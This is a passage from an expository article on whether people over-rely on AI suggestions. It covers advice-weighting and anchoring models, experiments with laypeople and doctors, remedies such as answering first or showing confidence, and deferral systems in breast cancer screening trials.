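where I is the person's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. A radiologist who moves from 30% to 55% after the software suggests 80% has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The formula fails when the initial estimate equals the advice. Researchers also often clip values below 0 or above 1, which Rosbach and colleagues warn can hide the true size of the effect.

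The harder problem is deciding what the weight should be. Rosbach and colleagues cite 0.5 as generally rational for well-meant, independent advice, and about 0.3 as what people typically give. But the best weight depends on how accurate each side is. If the two estimates are unbiased and their errors independent, the final estimate has the smallest expected squared error when

w = σ_I² / (σ_I² + σ_A²)

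where σ_I and σ_A are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the adviser's errors. Equal errors give 0.5. If the person's typical error is 20 points and the machine's is 10, the best weight is 0.8, and somebody who gives the machine 0.5 is under-relying on it. Rosbach and colleagues call it anchoring when pathologists give the machine's estimate nearly as much influence as their own, although this is close to the weight they cite as rational.

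A person can also follow the machine about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two problems by comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. Reliance loss comes from following the machine too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from failing to tell which suggestions to follow. They reanalysed an experiment that used questions from the US law school admission test. The researchers who ran it had suspected that explanations made people over-rely. Participants did follow the machine too often, but this caused very little loss, and most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

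A single score for appropriate reliance can hide this distinction, because when most suggestions are right, the score can rise simply because people follow more of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised such a score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not detectably differ between right and wrong advice.

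### The experiments in *Deciding Fast and Slow*

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tried to measure anchoring on a machine's suggestions directly. They start from Bayes' rule, which says how much new evidence should change a belief, and add an exponent to each term:

P(Y | D, M) ∝ P(D | Y)^α × P(M | Y)^β × P(Y)^γ

Here Y is a possible answer, D is what the person can see of the case and M is the machine's output. When all three exponents equal 1, this is ordinary Bayesian reasoning. Anchoring means β is greater than 1, so the machine's output counts for too much. The second radiologist above has a β of 2, so a suggestion that should have halved the odds of pneumonia quartered them. A larger β makes agreement with the machine more likely, so Rastogi and colleagues measured anchoring by the rate of agreement.

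In the first experiment by Rastogi and colleagues, 47 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, used ten facts about each student, such as past failures and weekly study hours, to predict whether the student would pass a course. During 15 practice cases, the researchers told participants that the machine suggesting answers was 85% accurate, and they chose those cases to match. In the 36 test cases, only 58.3% of the machine's suggestions were right, partly because the researchers had reversed eight correct ones. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. They rejected 48% of the reversed suggestions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The researchers concluded that more time reduces anchoring.

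The second experiment had 479 participants and 40 test cases. The machine was now given only seven of the ten facts, so the participants had information it lacked. One group worked without the machine's suggestions. The other four saw the suggestions but had different amounts of time, and one of these groups also saw whether the machine's confidence was low or high. The machine alone was right in 60% of cases.

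| Group | Seconds per case | Right, all cases | Right when a low-confidence suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestion | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| Constant time | about 18 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by confidence | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by confidence, with confidence shown | 25 if low, 10 if high | 61.9% | 43.8% |

This is weak evidence that giving people more time helps. On the low-confidence cases where the machine was wrong, people given 25 seconds did barely better than people given about 18. The improvement came in the group that also saw the machine's confidence. Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect of showing the confidence, since no group saw it without the matching time limits.

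### Collins's objection

In the blog post *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?* (Collins, 2025), Jason Collins argues that it was reasonable for the participants to follow the machine's advice, because the researchers had told them it was 85% accurate and the practice cases confirmed this. He attributes their errors to the false information.

The objection can be put in terms of the researchers' own model. For somebody who believes the machine is 85% accurate, a suggestion multiplies the odds of the suggested answer by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.7. For somebody who knows the true figure is 58.3%, it should multiply them by only 1.4. Turning 1.4 into 5.7 takes a β of about 5. A perfectly rational participant who trusts the researchers would give the same answers as a heavily anchored one who knows the truth, so the researchers cannot tell them apart by their rate of agreement with the machine.

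Collins also points out that two different processes could produce disagreement. A participant may start from the machine's answer and adjust too little, or may follow the machine unless there is a clear reason not to. Giving participants extra time doesn't show which process they are using, because either way they have more chance to notice a reason to depart from the machine's answer. He also has doubts about the data. The first experiment rests on one regression whose confidence interval barely excludes zero, and the researchers neither registered their analysis in advance nor published the data.

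Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, strengthen the objection by noting that there is no single correct Bayesian answer to compare people with unless one assumes what those people believe about the machine. Their experiment also casts doubt on models that only add exponents to Bayes' rule. They asked 377 people how likely it was that a person in a photograph was over 21, before and after a machine's recommendation. People changed their estimates most when the recommendation contradicted a judgement they were nearly certain of, whereas models with exponents predict the largest shifts among people who are undecided. Two non-Bayesian models predicted the averages better.

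Rastogi and colleagues assigned people to groups at random, so their experiments do show that wrong suggestions made people less accurate, though Collins is right that they do not show a bias. With 25 seconds each, people who saw a wrong low-confidence suggestion were right 37.5% of the time, against 61.8% for people who saw none. Participants still used some judgment. In the first experiment, they rejected about half to two-thirds of the reversed suggestions and only about 10% of the others, although Collins suspects an error in that last figure.

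The group without suggestions also shows that raw agreement can be misleading. When the machine was wrong with high confidence, these people were right only 29.8% of the time. There were only two possible answers, so in the other 70.2% of those cases they gave the same wrong answer as the machine without seeing its suggestion.

Collins goes further, saying that people follow machines too little more often than too much. He cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which combinations of people and AI usually did worse than the better of the two alone. That result doesn't establish his claim, because a team can also do worse than the machine if the person follows it about often enough but in the wrong cases.

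### When following the machine is rational

Suppose a task has two possible labels, and the machine is right in 90% of cases while a person working alone is right in 75%. If the person always follows the machine, they will be right in 90% of cases but will accept every wrong suggestion. If a study measures over-reliance by counting accepted errors, this person will get the worst possible score, even though following the machine raised their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

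It would be worse for the person to rely on their own judgement whenever they disagree with the machine. If their errors are independent, the two disagree in 300 of every 1,000 cases, and the machine is right in 225 of those. The person needs a reason specific to the case to override it. If the machine is equally accurate on both labels, the person's own evidence has to favour the other answer by more than 9 to 1, so they must be over 90% sure without considering the machine's suggestion. This threshold is lower where one kind of error is much more harmful than the other.

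Fok and Weld give a more extreme example, in which the person is 60% accurate and the machine 99.999%. Someone who is unsure of the answer should follow the machine, even if the machine later turns out to have been wrong. They also say that knowing when a system is likely to be wrong could justify a more selective policy. For example, a photographer may know that automatic exposure fails on snowy landscapes. A user who knows that a system rarely raises false alarms may accept its positive results and check only the negative ones.

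If the first person takes part in an experiment where the machine is right only half the time, always following it gives 50% accuracy, which is 25 points worse than working alone. Always following it is still as reasonable as before if the person has good reason to expect 90% accuracy and nobody tells them that it has changed. But if they know the true figure, and so know that the suggestions are worthless, following them against their own judgement is over-reliance.

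The mix of cases can also make a harmful remedy look useful. A warning message might lead people who would otherwise always follow the machine to reject 40% of its wrong suggestions and one in 15 of its right ones. In 1,000 test cases where the machine is right half the time, the number of correct answers would rise from 500 to 667. In 1,000 ordinary cases where the machine is right 90% of the time, it would fall from 900 to 880. At 90% accuracy, the warning helps only if people reject wrong suggestions at more than nine times the rate of right ones, and in this example they reject them at six times the rate.

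### What a study must show

Before researchers can call agreement with a machine's suggestion a bias, they need to know how people answer without it. The safest comparison is a separate group that never sees the suggestion, because asking everyone for a provisional judgement may change how they examine the case. Researchers also need to know how accurate participants believed the machine to be, and whether they had good grounds for that belief. They can then check for over-reliance, which means accepting the suggestion when rejecting it had the better expected result, given what participants could see.

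Showing why people followed a suggestion takes further evidence. To show anchoring, researchers need evidence that the suggestion moved people's answers more than its information justified. The clearest test would use a suggestion that participants know is random, like the number on the wheel of fortune. To show automation bias, researchers need to observe how people searched for information, for instance whether a radiologist opened the image and looked at the relevant part of the lung.

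## Why experts accept wrong suggestions, and what reduces it

The participants in *Deciding Fast and Slow* were online workers with no training in the task. Doctors have years of practice, and their mistakes can kill people, so they might be harder to mislead. Several research groups have tested this by giving doctors a mix of right and wrong suggestions.

### Experiments with doctors

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for mammogram findings. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers had simulated the system. The first ten suggestions were right, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

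| Radiologists | Accuracy with a right suggestion | Accuracy with a wrong suggestion | Accuracy over all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

The last column is the average of the other two, weighted 28 to 12. A radiologist who accepted every suggestion without looking at the images would have scored 70%, higher than two of the three groups. Those two groups erred on about a fifth of the cases with correct suggestions and at least three-quarters of the cases with wrong ones.

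Diagnostic Imaging notes that the study had no comparison with unaided reading. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard enough that the radiologists would have misjudged them anyway.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested 138 radiologists and 127 physicians from internal and emergency medicine on eight chest X-rays. Each participant received correct advice on six cases and wrong advice on two. Human experts wrote all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Both groups of doctors were much more accurate when the advice was correct. On the two cases with wrong advice, 28% of the radiologists got both wrong and 28% got both right. Among the other physicians, 42% got both wrong and 17% got both right. This study had no unaided group either.

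Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought a machine had produced it, but the label made no significant difference to their accuracy, and wrong advice misled them about as much either way. The problem may therefore have less to do with automation than with receiving an answer before working one out.

*Automation bias in action*, a 2026 study by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read mammograms first unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial AI software. On 14 cancers that the software had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% unaided to 39% with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. On 14 normal mammograms where the software raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%.

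The suspicion scores that the software attaches to the regions it marks may explain that surprising second result. On one normal mammogram, six of the ten readers raised a false alarm unaided, but only two did with the software, whose scores on that image were 35% or lower. A low score may reassure a reader even when the software's mark counts as a false alarm. Alternatively, readers may simply have recalled fewer women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the order may have contributed.

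Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) studied systematically biased models in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. Clinicians read nine cases of acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Two of the cases came without AI, to establish a baseline (HealthDay, 2023). The survey had 572 participants and ran between April 2022 and January 2023, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Standard models raised clinicians' accuracy above the baseline, and biased models lowered it.

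Later trials used language models, which can produce a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians. All had taken a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Half the physicians received the model's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

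The first group's leading diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases and the second group's in 76.1%. If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, accuracy on those was about 62%. Every physician had access to ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether flawed advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026) cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline without advice.

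All these doctors worked on test cases, and they may be more careful with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026) reports a trial in real clinics, where a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had a chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The researchers take this as strong evidence that physicians were not adopting the chatbot's output directly. Physicians could still have trusted the chatbot wrongly in a few cases, without leaving a pattern that a classifier could find.

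### The effort of checking

Checking a suggestion helps only if the suggestion is wrong and the check reveals the error. Suppose a thorough second look at a scan takes three minutes, the software is wrong on 5% of scans, and a second look catches half of its errors. A radiologist would then spend two hours checking 40 scans to catch one error, on average. As the software improves, the radiologist has to spend more time checking for each error caught.

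Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, cite psychological research showing that people weigh mental effort against its expected benefit in this way. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify. The X-ray results from Gaube and colleagues fit this pattern, since wrong advice did a lot of damage on two cases where the abnormality was in a place readers often overlook, such as behind the heart or at the top of the lungs.

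Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eye movements as they searched. On the cancers that the software had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the software and 0.47 without it, and each fixation was slightly shorter with it. These changes are small compared with a 32-point fall in sensitivity, so readers may also have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

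AI can also improve how radiologists search an image. In a study of 12 radiologists and 150 mammograms (Hall, 2025, in *Mammography Study*), the radiologists looked longer at areas containing lesions when they had AI support. They were also slightly better at ranking suspicious mammograms above normal ones, although their sensitivity and specificity did not change. Software seems to draw attention to whatever it marks, which helps when the marks are right.

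### Doubt about one's own answer

Inexperienced doctors have more reason to doubt themselves, and in most studies they were easier to mislead. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, inexperienced radiologists had an average bias score of 4.0 when the suggested rating was too high, compared with 1.2 for very experienced radiologists.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) found a similar difference among nine readers who examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the software wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 63% of readings without AI, but in only 23% with it. For moderately experienced readers, the figure fell from 60% to 47%. For very experienced readers, it was 63% with and without AI. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

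Experience is an imperfect proxy for confidence, because experienced readers also know more. A study of veterinary radiologists by Fogliato and colleagues allows a more direct comparison, between easy and hard findings. On findings where radiologists often disagree, those who saw the AI's answer from the start reported 73% of the abnormalities it flagged, compared with 64% for those who gave their own answer first. On the easier findings there was almost no gap.

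In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), radiology residents explained why they changed their answers after seeing AI output. When they changed a rating, some said the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked, and others said they trusted it more than their first judgement. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason they gave was trust in the AI. A doctor can therefore become more confident because the AI agrees, without looking at the image again.

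### A record of good performance

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) states that the ten correct suggestions at the start of the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues served to establish the system's credibility. Every participant saw these suggestions first, so their effect is unknown. Wrong advice can also do harm before a system has built a good record. Gaube and colleagues randomised the order of their cases, so some participants could have seen a wrong suggestion first.

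People respond to an AI's record when they can see it. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) examined three studies that had data for each trial. Participants gradually came to agree more with a better-performing AI, but only when they received informative signals about its performance. This is reasonable as long as the AI's record comes from cases like the ones that follow.

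### Time pressure and fear of blame

The registry entry for the Pakistani trial, reproduced by MedPath, lists time constraints, tiredness on long shifts and diffusion of responsibility as factors that can worsen automation bias. The trial did not test time pressure, since everyone had the same 75 minutes. Rastogi and colleagues did vary the time, but they studied laypeople and found only weak evidence that extra time helps.

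Fear of blame could make doctors more likely to accept the software's suggestions or more likely to question them. A radiologist who overrules the software and misses a cancer has to explain a recorded disagreement, but one who accepts a wrong suggestion is usually responsible for the report too. Dratsch told RSNA that making users feel accountable for their own decisions can reduce automation bias, which suggests that some fear of blame might help.

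The study by Fogliato and colleagues offers weak evidence that radiologists may be uneasy about overruling an AI. When radiologists who saw the AI's answer at once reported a finding it had not flagged, they wanted a colleague's opinion 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who had given their own answer first. The margins of error overlap, and asking a colleague may reflect doubt about the finding more than fear of blame.

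### Recording a provisional judgement

One possible remedy is to make experts answer before they see the suggestion. Fogliato and colleagues tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image. The other eight recorded a provisional judgement first, then saw the output and could revise their answer.

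The AI gave a confidence figure for each finding and flagged those at 60% or above. Radiologists who saw everything at once reported 20% of the findings just below that threshold as present, and 48% of those just above it. In the other group, the figures were 25% and 40%. The flag added no information to the confidence figure beside it, so the jump at the threshold comes close to showing anchoring in the strict sense. The anchoring was minimal for findings that needed urgent care.

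Answering first reduced agreement with the AI whether it was right or wrong. On the findings with the most reliable correct answers, the results were:

| | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI output shown at once | 96% | 62% |
| Provisional judgement first | 94% | 66% |

When the radiologists answered before seeing the AI's answer, their accuracy fell by two points on findings the AI got right and rose by four points on findings it got wrong, although both differences are uncertain because the study was small. The AI was right on 94% of findings, so answering first would lower overall accuracy by about 1.6 points. It would have no net effect if the AI were wrong about a third of the time.

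Answering before seeing the AI's suggestion took no detectable extra time, with both groups averaging about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who answered first found the AI less useful and revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements. They may have anchored on their own first answers instead of the AI's suggestions.

A later trial with a language model found no clear advantage to answering before or after seeing the AI's analysis. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 US physicians up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its reasoning with theirs. Physicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when they saw its analysis first and 82% when they answered first, but the last two scores did not differ significantly. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, however, those who saw the AI's analysis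 first did 8.9% better. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial provides little evidence about over-reliance on wrong advice.

Having physicians answer first created a new problem, because they pasted their provisional answers into the chat along with the case, and the model tended to repeat them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time when the physician had gone first, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. The physician's answer sometimes influenced the model despite instructions to disregard it. An independent second opinion would require hiding the provisional answer from the model.

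### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can use its suggestion. The system can ask for a provisional judgement first, show the suggestion only on request, or make people wait while a deliberately slow program loads. In experiments with laypeople, Buçinca and colleagues found that asking for a provisional judgement reduced reliance on wrong advice. Fogliato and colleagues summarise the wider research as showing that cognitive forcing improves performance and reduces reliance on AI, but makes each decision take longer.

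There is little evidence that these methods work on experts. Gaube and colleagues suggested that showing advice only on request might reduce over-reliance. In the Pakistani trial, physicians could choose whether to consult the advice, and flawed advice still lowered their scores. The trial had no group that saw the advice automatically, so its results don't show whether having the choice helped.

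### Explanations

An explanation could in principle reduce over-reliance without reducing justified reliance, by showing the expert when the machine's reasoning is bad. Jabbour and colleagues tested this idea under favourable conditions, because some of their explanations showed plainly that the biased model was using irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The explanations did not help clinicians recover from the decline in accuracy that the biased model caused, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

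Other studies have found that explanations have little effect in either direction. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw which parts of the image had influenced it. The last increase was not statistically significant. In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), doctors did not follow the AI's suggestions significantly more when these came with explanations, perhaps because the suggestions alone had already persuaded everyone who was open to persuasion.

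*Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool* (2025) reports more hopeful results from a test of software for recognising genetic syndromes from photographs of faces. When the software was wrong, users' confidence fell by 0.154 with explanations and 0.056 without them. When it was right, their confidence rose more with explanations than without. Good explanations should have both effects, but the standard errors were large. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* warns that explanations can also make a wrong recommendation more convincing.

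### Displayed confidence

Showing people the machine's confidence should help them check the right cases, provided the machine is well calibrated. In Rastogi and colleagues' experiment with laypeople, the group that saw confidence levels followed fewer of the wrong suggestions made with low confidence, but its overall accuracy barely changed.

The best evidence from doctors comes from *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026). They gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases and optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence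 interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The published summary does not report results separately for sound and flawed recommendations, so it is unclear whether the lights reduced only over-reliance or made physicians more suspicious of every recommendation. Because half the recommendations were flawed, general suspicion could also have raised the average. The ratings came from three other language models, so the physicians received extra opinions about each case as well as a warning. A hospital would have to run those models on every case, and their errors would matter too.

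### Do people and machines together beat the better of the two?

The meta-analysis that Collins cites, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

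The result depends on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. The combination beat both the person alone and the AI alone when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). One research group ran the same experiment on different tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. At identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

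The AI systems in these experiments are now old. As systems improve, they will outperform people on more tasks, and on such tasks people working with AI have tended to do worse than the AI alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), physicians scored 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*. These physicians relied too little on GPT-4, so remedies that reduce all reliance might have made them do worse. Physicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues made better use of GPT-4, but still did only about as well as the model alone.

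In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed, a person made the final decision after receiving input from the AI. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the work to the person and the AI in advance, which is closer to learning to defer. Those combinations did slightly better than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = 0.22), but the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss.

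Neither explanations nor displayed confidence made a significant difference in the meta-analysis. Berger and colleagues think this is because most participants had no chance to learn. They reanalysed the same research and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included feedback on whether answers were right. When people had explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When people had both, combinations tended to do better (g = 0.30), although that estimate comes from only 24 of the 370 results and its uncertainty range includes zero.

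No study in the set compared the same task with and without feedback, so the difference could have other causes. Feedback is also hard to provide in some of the work where it would matter most. Taib and colleagues needed three years of follow-up to confirm that a mammogram was normal.

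## Whether deferral itself leads to over-reliance

Doctors sometimes accept wrong suggestions, but this counts against learning to defer only if a deferral system shows them suggestions. The over-reliance charge from Banerjee and colleagues takes this for granted. It has four steps:

1. The machine decides the retained cases.
2. The expert sees those decisions and could change them.
3. Seeing them anchors the expert, who then accepts wrong ones.
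4. Human oversight of the machine is therefore lost.

The argument fails at the claim that the expert sees the machine's decisions. Its other claims have more support. The machine decides the retained cases by definition, and experiments with doctors support the claim that seeing a wrong decision can lead an expert to accept it, although they rarely show that anchoring is the reason.

### Nobody reviews a retained case

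Under separation of responsibilities, the machine alone is responsible for the decision on a case it does not defer. Yet Banerjee and colleagues write that when the machine outputs a decision, the human is "tempted to simply stick to it". The human has no decision to make on such a case, and so has no opportunity to stick to the machine's.

The conclusion could still be true, because if nobody looks at the retained cases, they get no individual human oversight at all. But this is a different fault from anchoring, and remedies for anchoring, such as asking for a provisional judgement, don't help when no person is reviewing the case. The important factors are how carefully the developers tested the deferral rule, how many cases it retains, and whether anyone checks the results later.

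*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial in which a system screened 900 people with diabetes for eye disease, with no specialist checking the images. The system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%. It therefore missed about one case in eight, and no doctor's bias contributed to those errors.

People can still over-rely on such a system when they decide to install it. The same review gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, which raises alerts about hospital patients who may have sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals used it before anyone evaluated it independently. A later test on data from 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and about 88% of its alerts were false. The model is not a deferral system, but a hospital could make the same mistake with a deferral rule that passes too few cases to human experts.

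The objection that deferral leads to over-reliance therefore does not apply to learning to defer as its developers define it. Real systems often follow that definition less strictly, and over-reliance can then arise in three ways. An expert may have to sign off the cases the system decides itself, the system may show its prediction along with a deferred case, or people may take the absence of a flag as proof that a case is safe. Breast cancer screening provides evidence on all three.

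### Signing off cases the machine has cleared

A radiologist who must sign a report based on the machine's decision is working with a suggestion, whatever the developers call the system. PRAIM, the large German study of Vara's software, provides a real example.

In the German programme, two radiologists read every mammogram independently. If either finds it suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) report in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* that the AI software tagged 56.7% of mammograms as normal, but radiologists still read them. The radiologists could use either Vara's viewer or their usual software. The AI group included every examination where at least one of the two readers used Vara's viewer.

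The analysis covered 461,818 women. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3.

These overall results don't show whether readers trusted the "normal" tag too much. The unadjusted figures for the tagged mammograms alone are more informative:

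| Mammograms tagged normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
| Biopsies per 10,000 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Readers sent about the same share of these mammograms to a consensus conference as in the control group, and recalled slightly more women. If the tag had made them careless, they would probably have sent fewer to the conference. But the cancer detection rate was only 55% of the control group's, with a rough 95% interval from 31% to just under 100%.

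One possible reason is that the tag led doctors to dismiss real cancers when they later decided whether to do a biopsy. Another is that the two groups contained different mammograms. Radiologists chose their software case by case, and the usual software had some better tools for examining suspicious images. A radiologist who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram may have switched to the usual software, which would have moved cancers into the control group. In 59% of the AI group's examinations, only one of the two readers used Vara's viewer.

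Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on tagged mammograms and 30 seconds on those with neither a tag nor an alert. This is weak evidence of over-reliance, because tagged mammograms are presumably easier to read and the researchers could not time the control group. Eisemann and colleagues, some of whom list Vara as their affiliation, suggest that the tags "may exploit automation bias" to reduce false recalls. The unadjusted figures don't support this, since women with tagged mammograms were no less likely to be recalled in the AI group than in the control group.

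When radiologists in the study's AI group signed off on tagged mammograms, they found one cancer for about every 7,700. At the mean reading time of 39 seconds, one reader would need about 84 hours to read that many.

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a form of true deferral, in which nobody read the tagged mammograms. The detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and the recall rate 15% lower. The modelled rates can't include cancers that the software and both radiologists missed, which will appear only in follow-up.

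Signing off also exposes the doctor to blame. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a clinician may be liable for misdiagnosis after following a wrong recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. The review cites an opinion article by Sokol recommending that clinicians record a reason for their decision other than the machine's output. That seems workable for a difficult diagnosis, but clinicians reviewing 150,000 mammograms that look normal would probably end up recording a stock phrase.

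### Showing the machine's opinion on a deferred case

When a system defers a case to an expert but still shows its own prediction, the expert may anchor on that prediction in the cases where the machine is least reliable.

MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial of AI in breast screening, tested a version of this (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*). For half of the women, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Every mammogram was therefore read by at least one radiologist, and the score determined only whether a second would read it. The other half of the women had standard double reading without AI.

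Radiologists in the AI group saw every mammogram's risk score in their list of cases. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious regions, but the researchers told the radiologists to view the unmarked image first. The researchers also told them to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm. Agreement with the software on those mammograms partly reflected this instruction, so it would not be evidence of bias.

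Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) report in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* that radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Those using AI did 44.2% fewer readings and had almost the same rate of false alarms.

In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. They counted interval cancers, which are cancers not detected at screening but diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without (about 93). The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the trial met its target of ruling out an increase of more than 20%. Sensitivity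 was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

If radiologists had relied heavily on misleading low scores, the number of interval cancers should have risen, and overall it did not. This is reassuring about the procedure as a whole, but it doesn't rule out over-reliance, because better detection among high-scoring mammograms could have offset cancers missed among low-scoring ones. One radiologist instead of two read each low-scoring mammogram, and that radiologist saw the reassuring score. With high-scoring mammograms, radiologists also saw marks and sometimes an instruction to recall. To isolate the effect of seeing the score, researchers would need another group in which the software assigned the readers but the radiologists didn't see the scores.

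In PRAIM, by contrast, radiologists first read suspicious mammograms without a mark or an alert. If they judged one normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed them the suspicious region and prompted them to reconsider. Radiologists made these provisional judgements in routine work, and they did not simply give in to the alerts, rejecting 1,156 of the 2,233 they saw (52%). The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Follow-up is needed to show how many of the rejected alerts were right.

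Another option is to hide the machine's opinion during the first reading. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that radiologists in the ScreenTrustCAD study did not see the AI results. If the AI scored a mammogram above a set threshold, it went to a consensus discussion even if neither radiologist had selected it. Radiologists can't anchor on an opinion they haven't seen, though they could still defer to it in the discussion.

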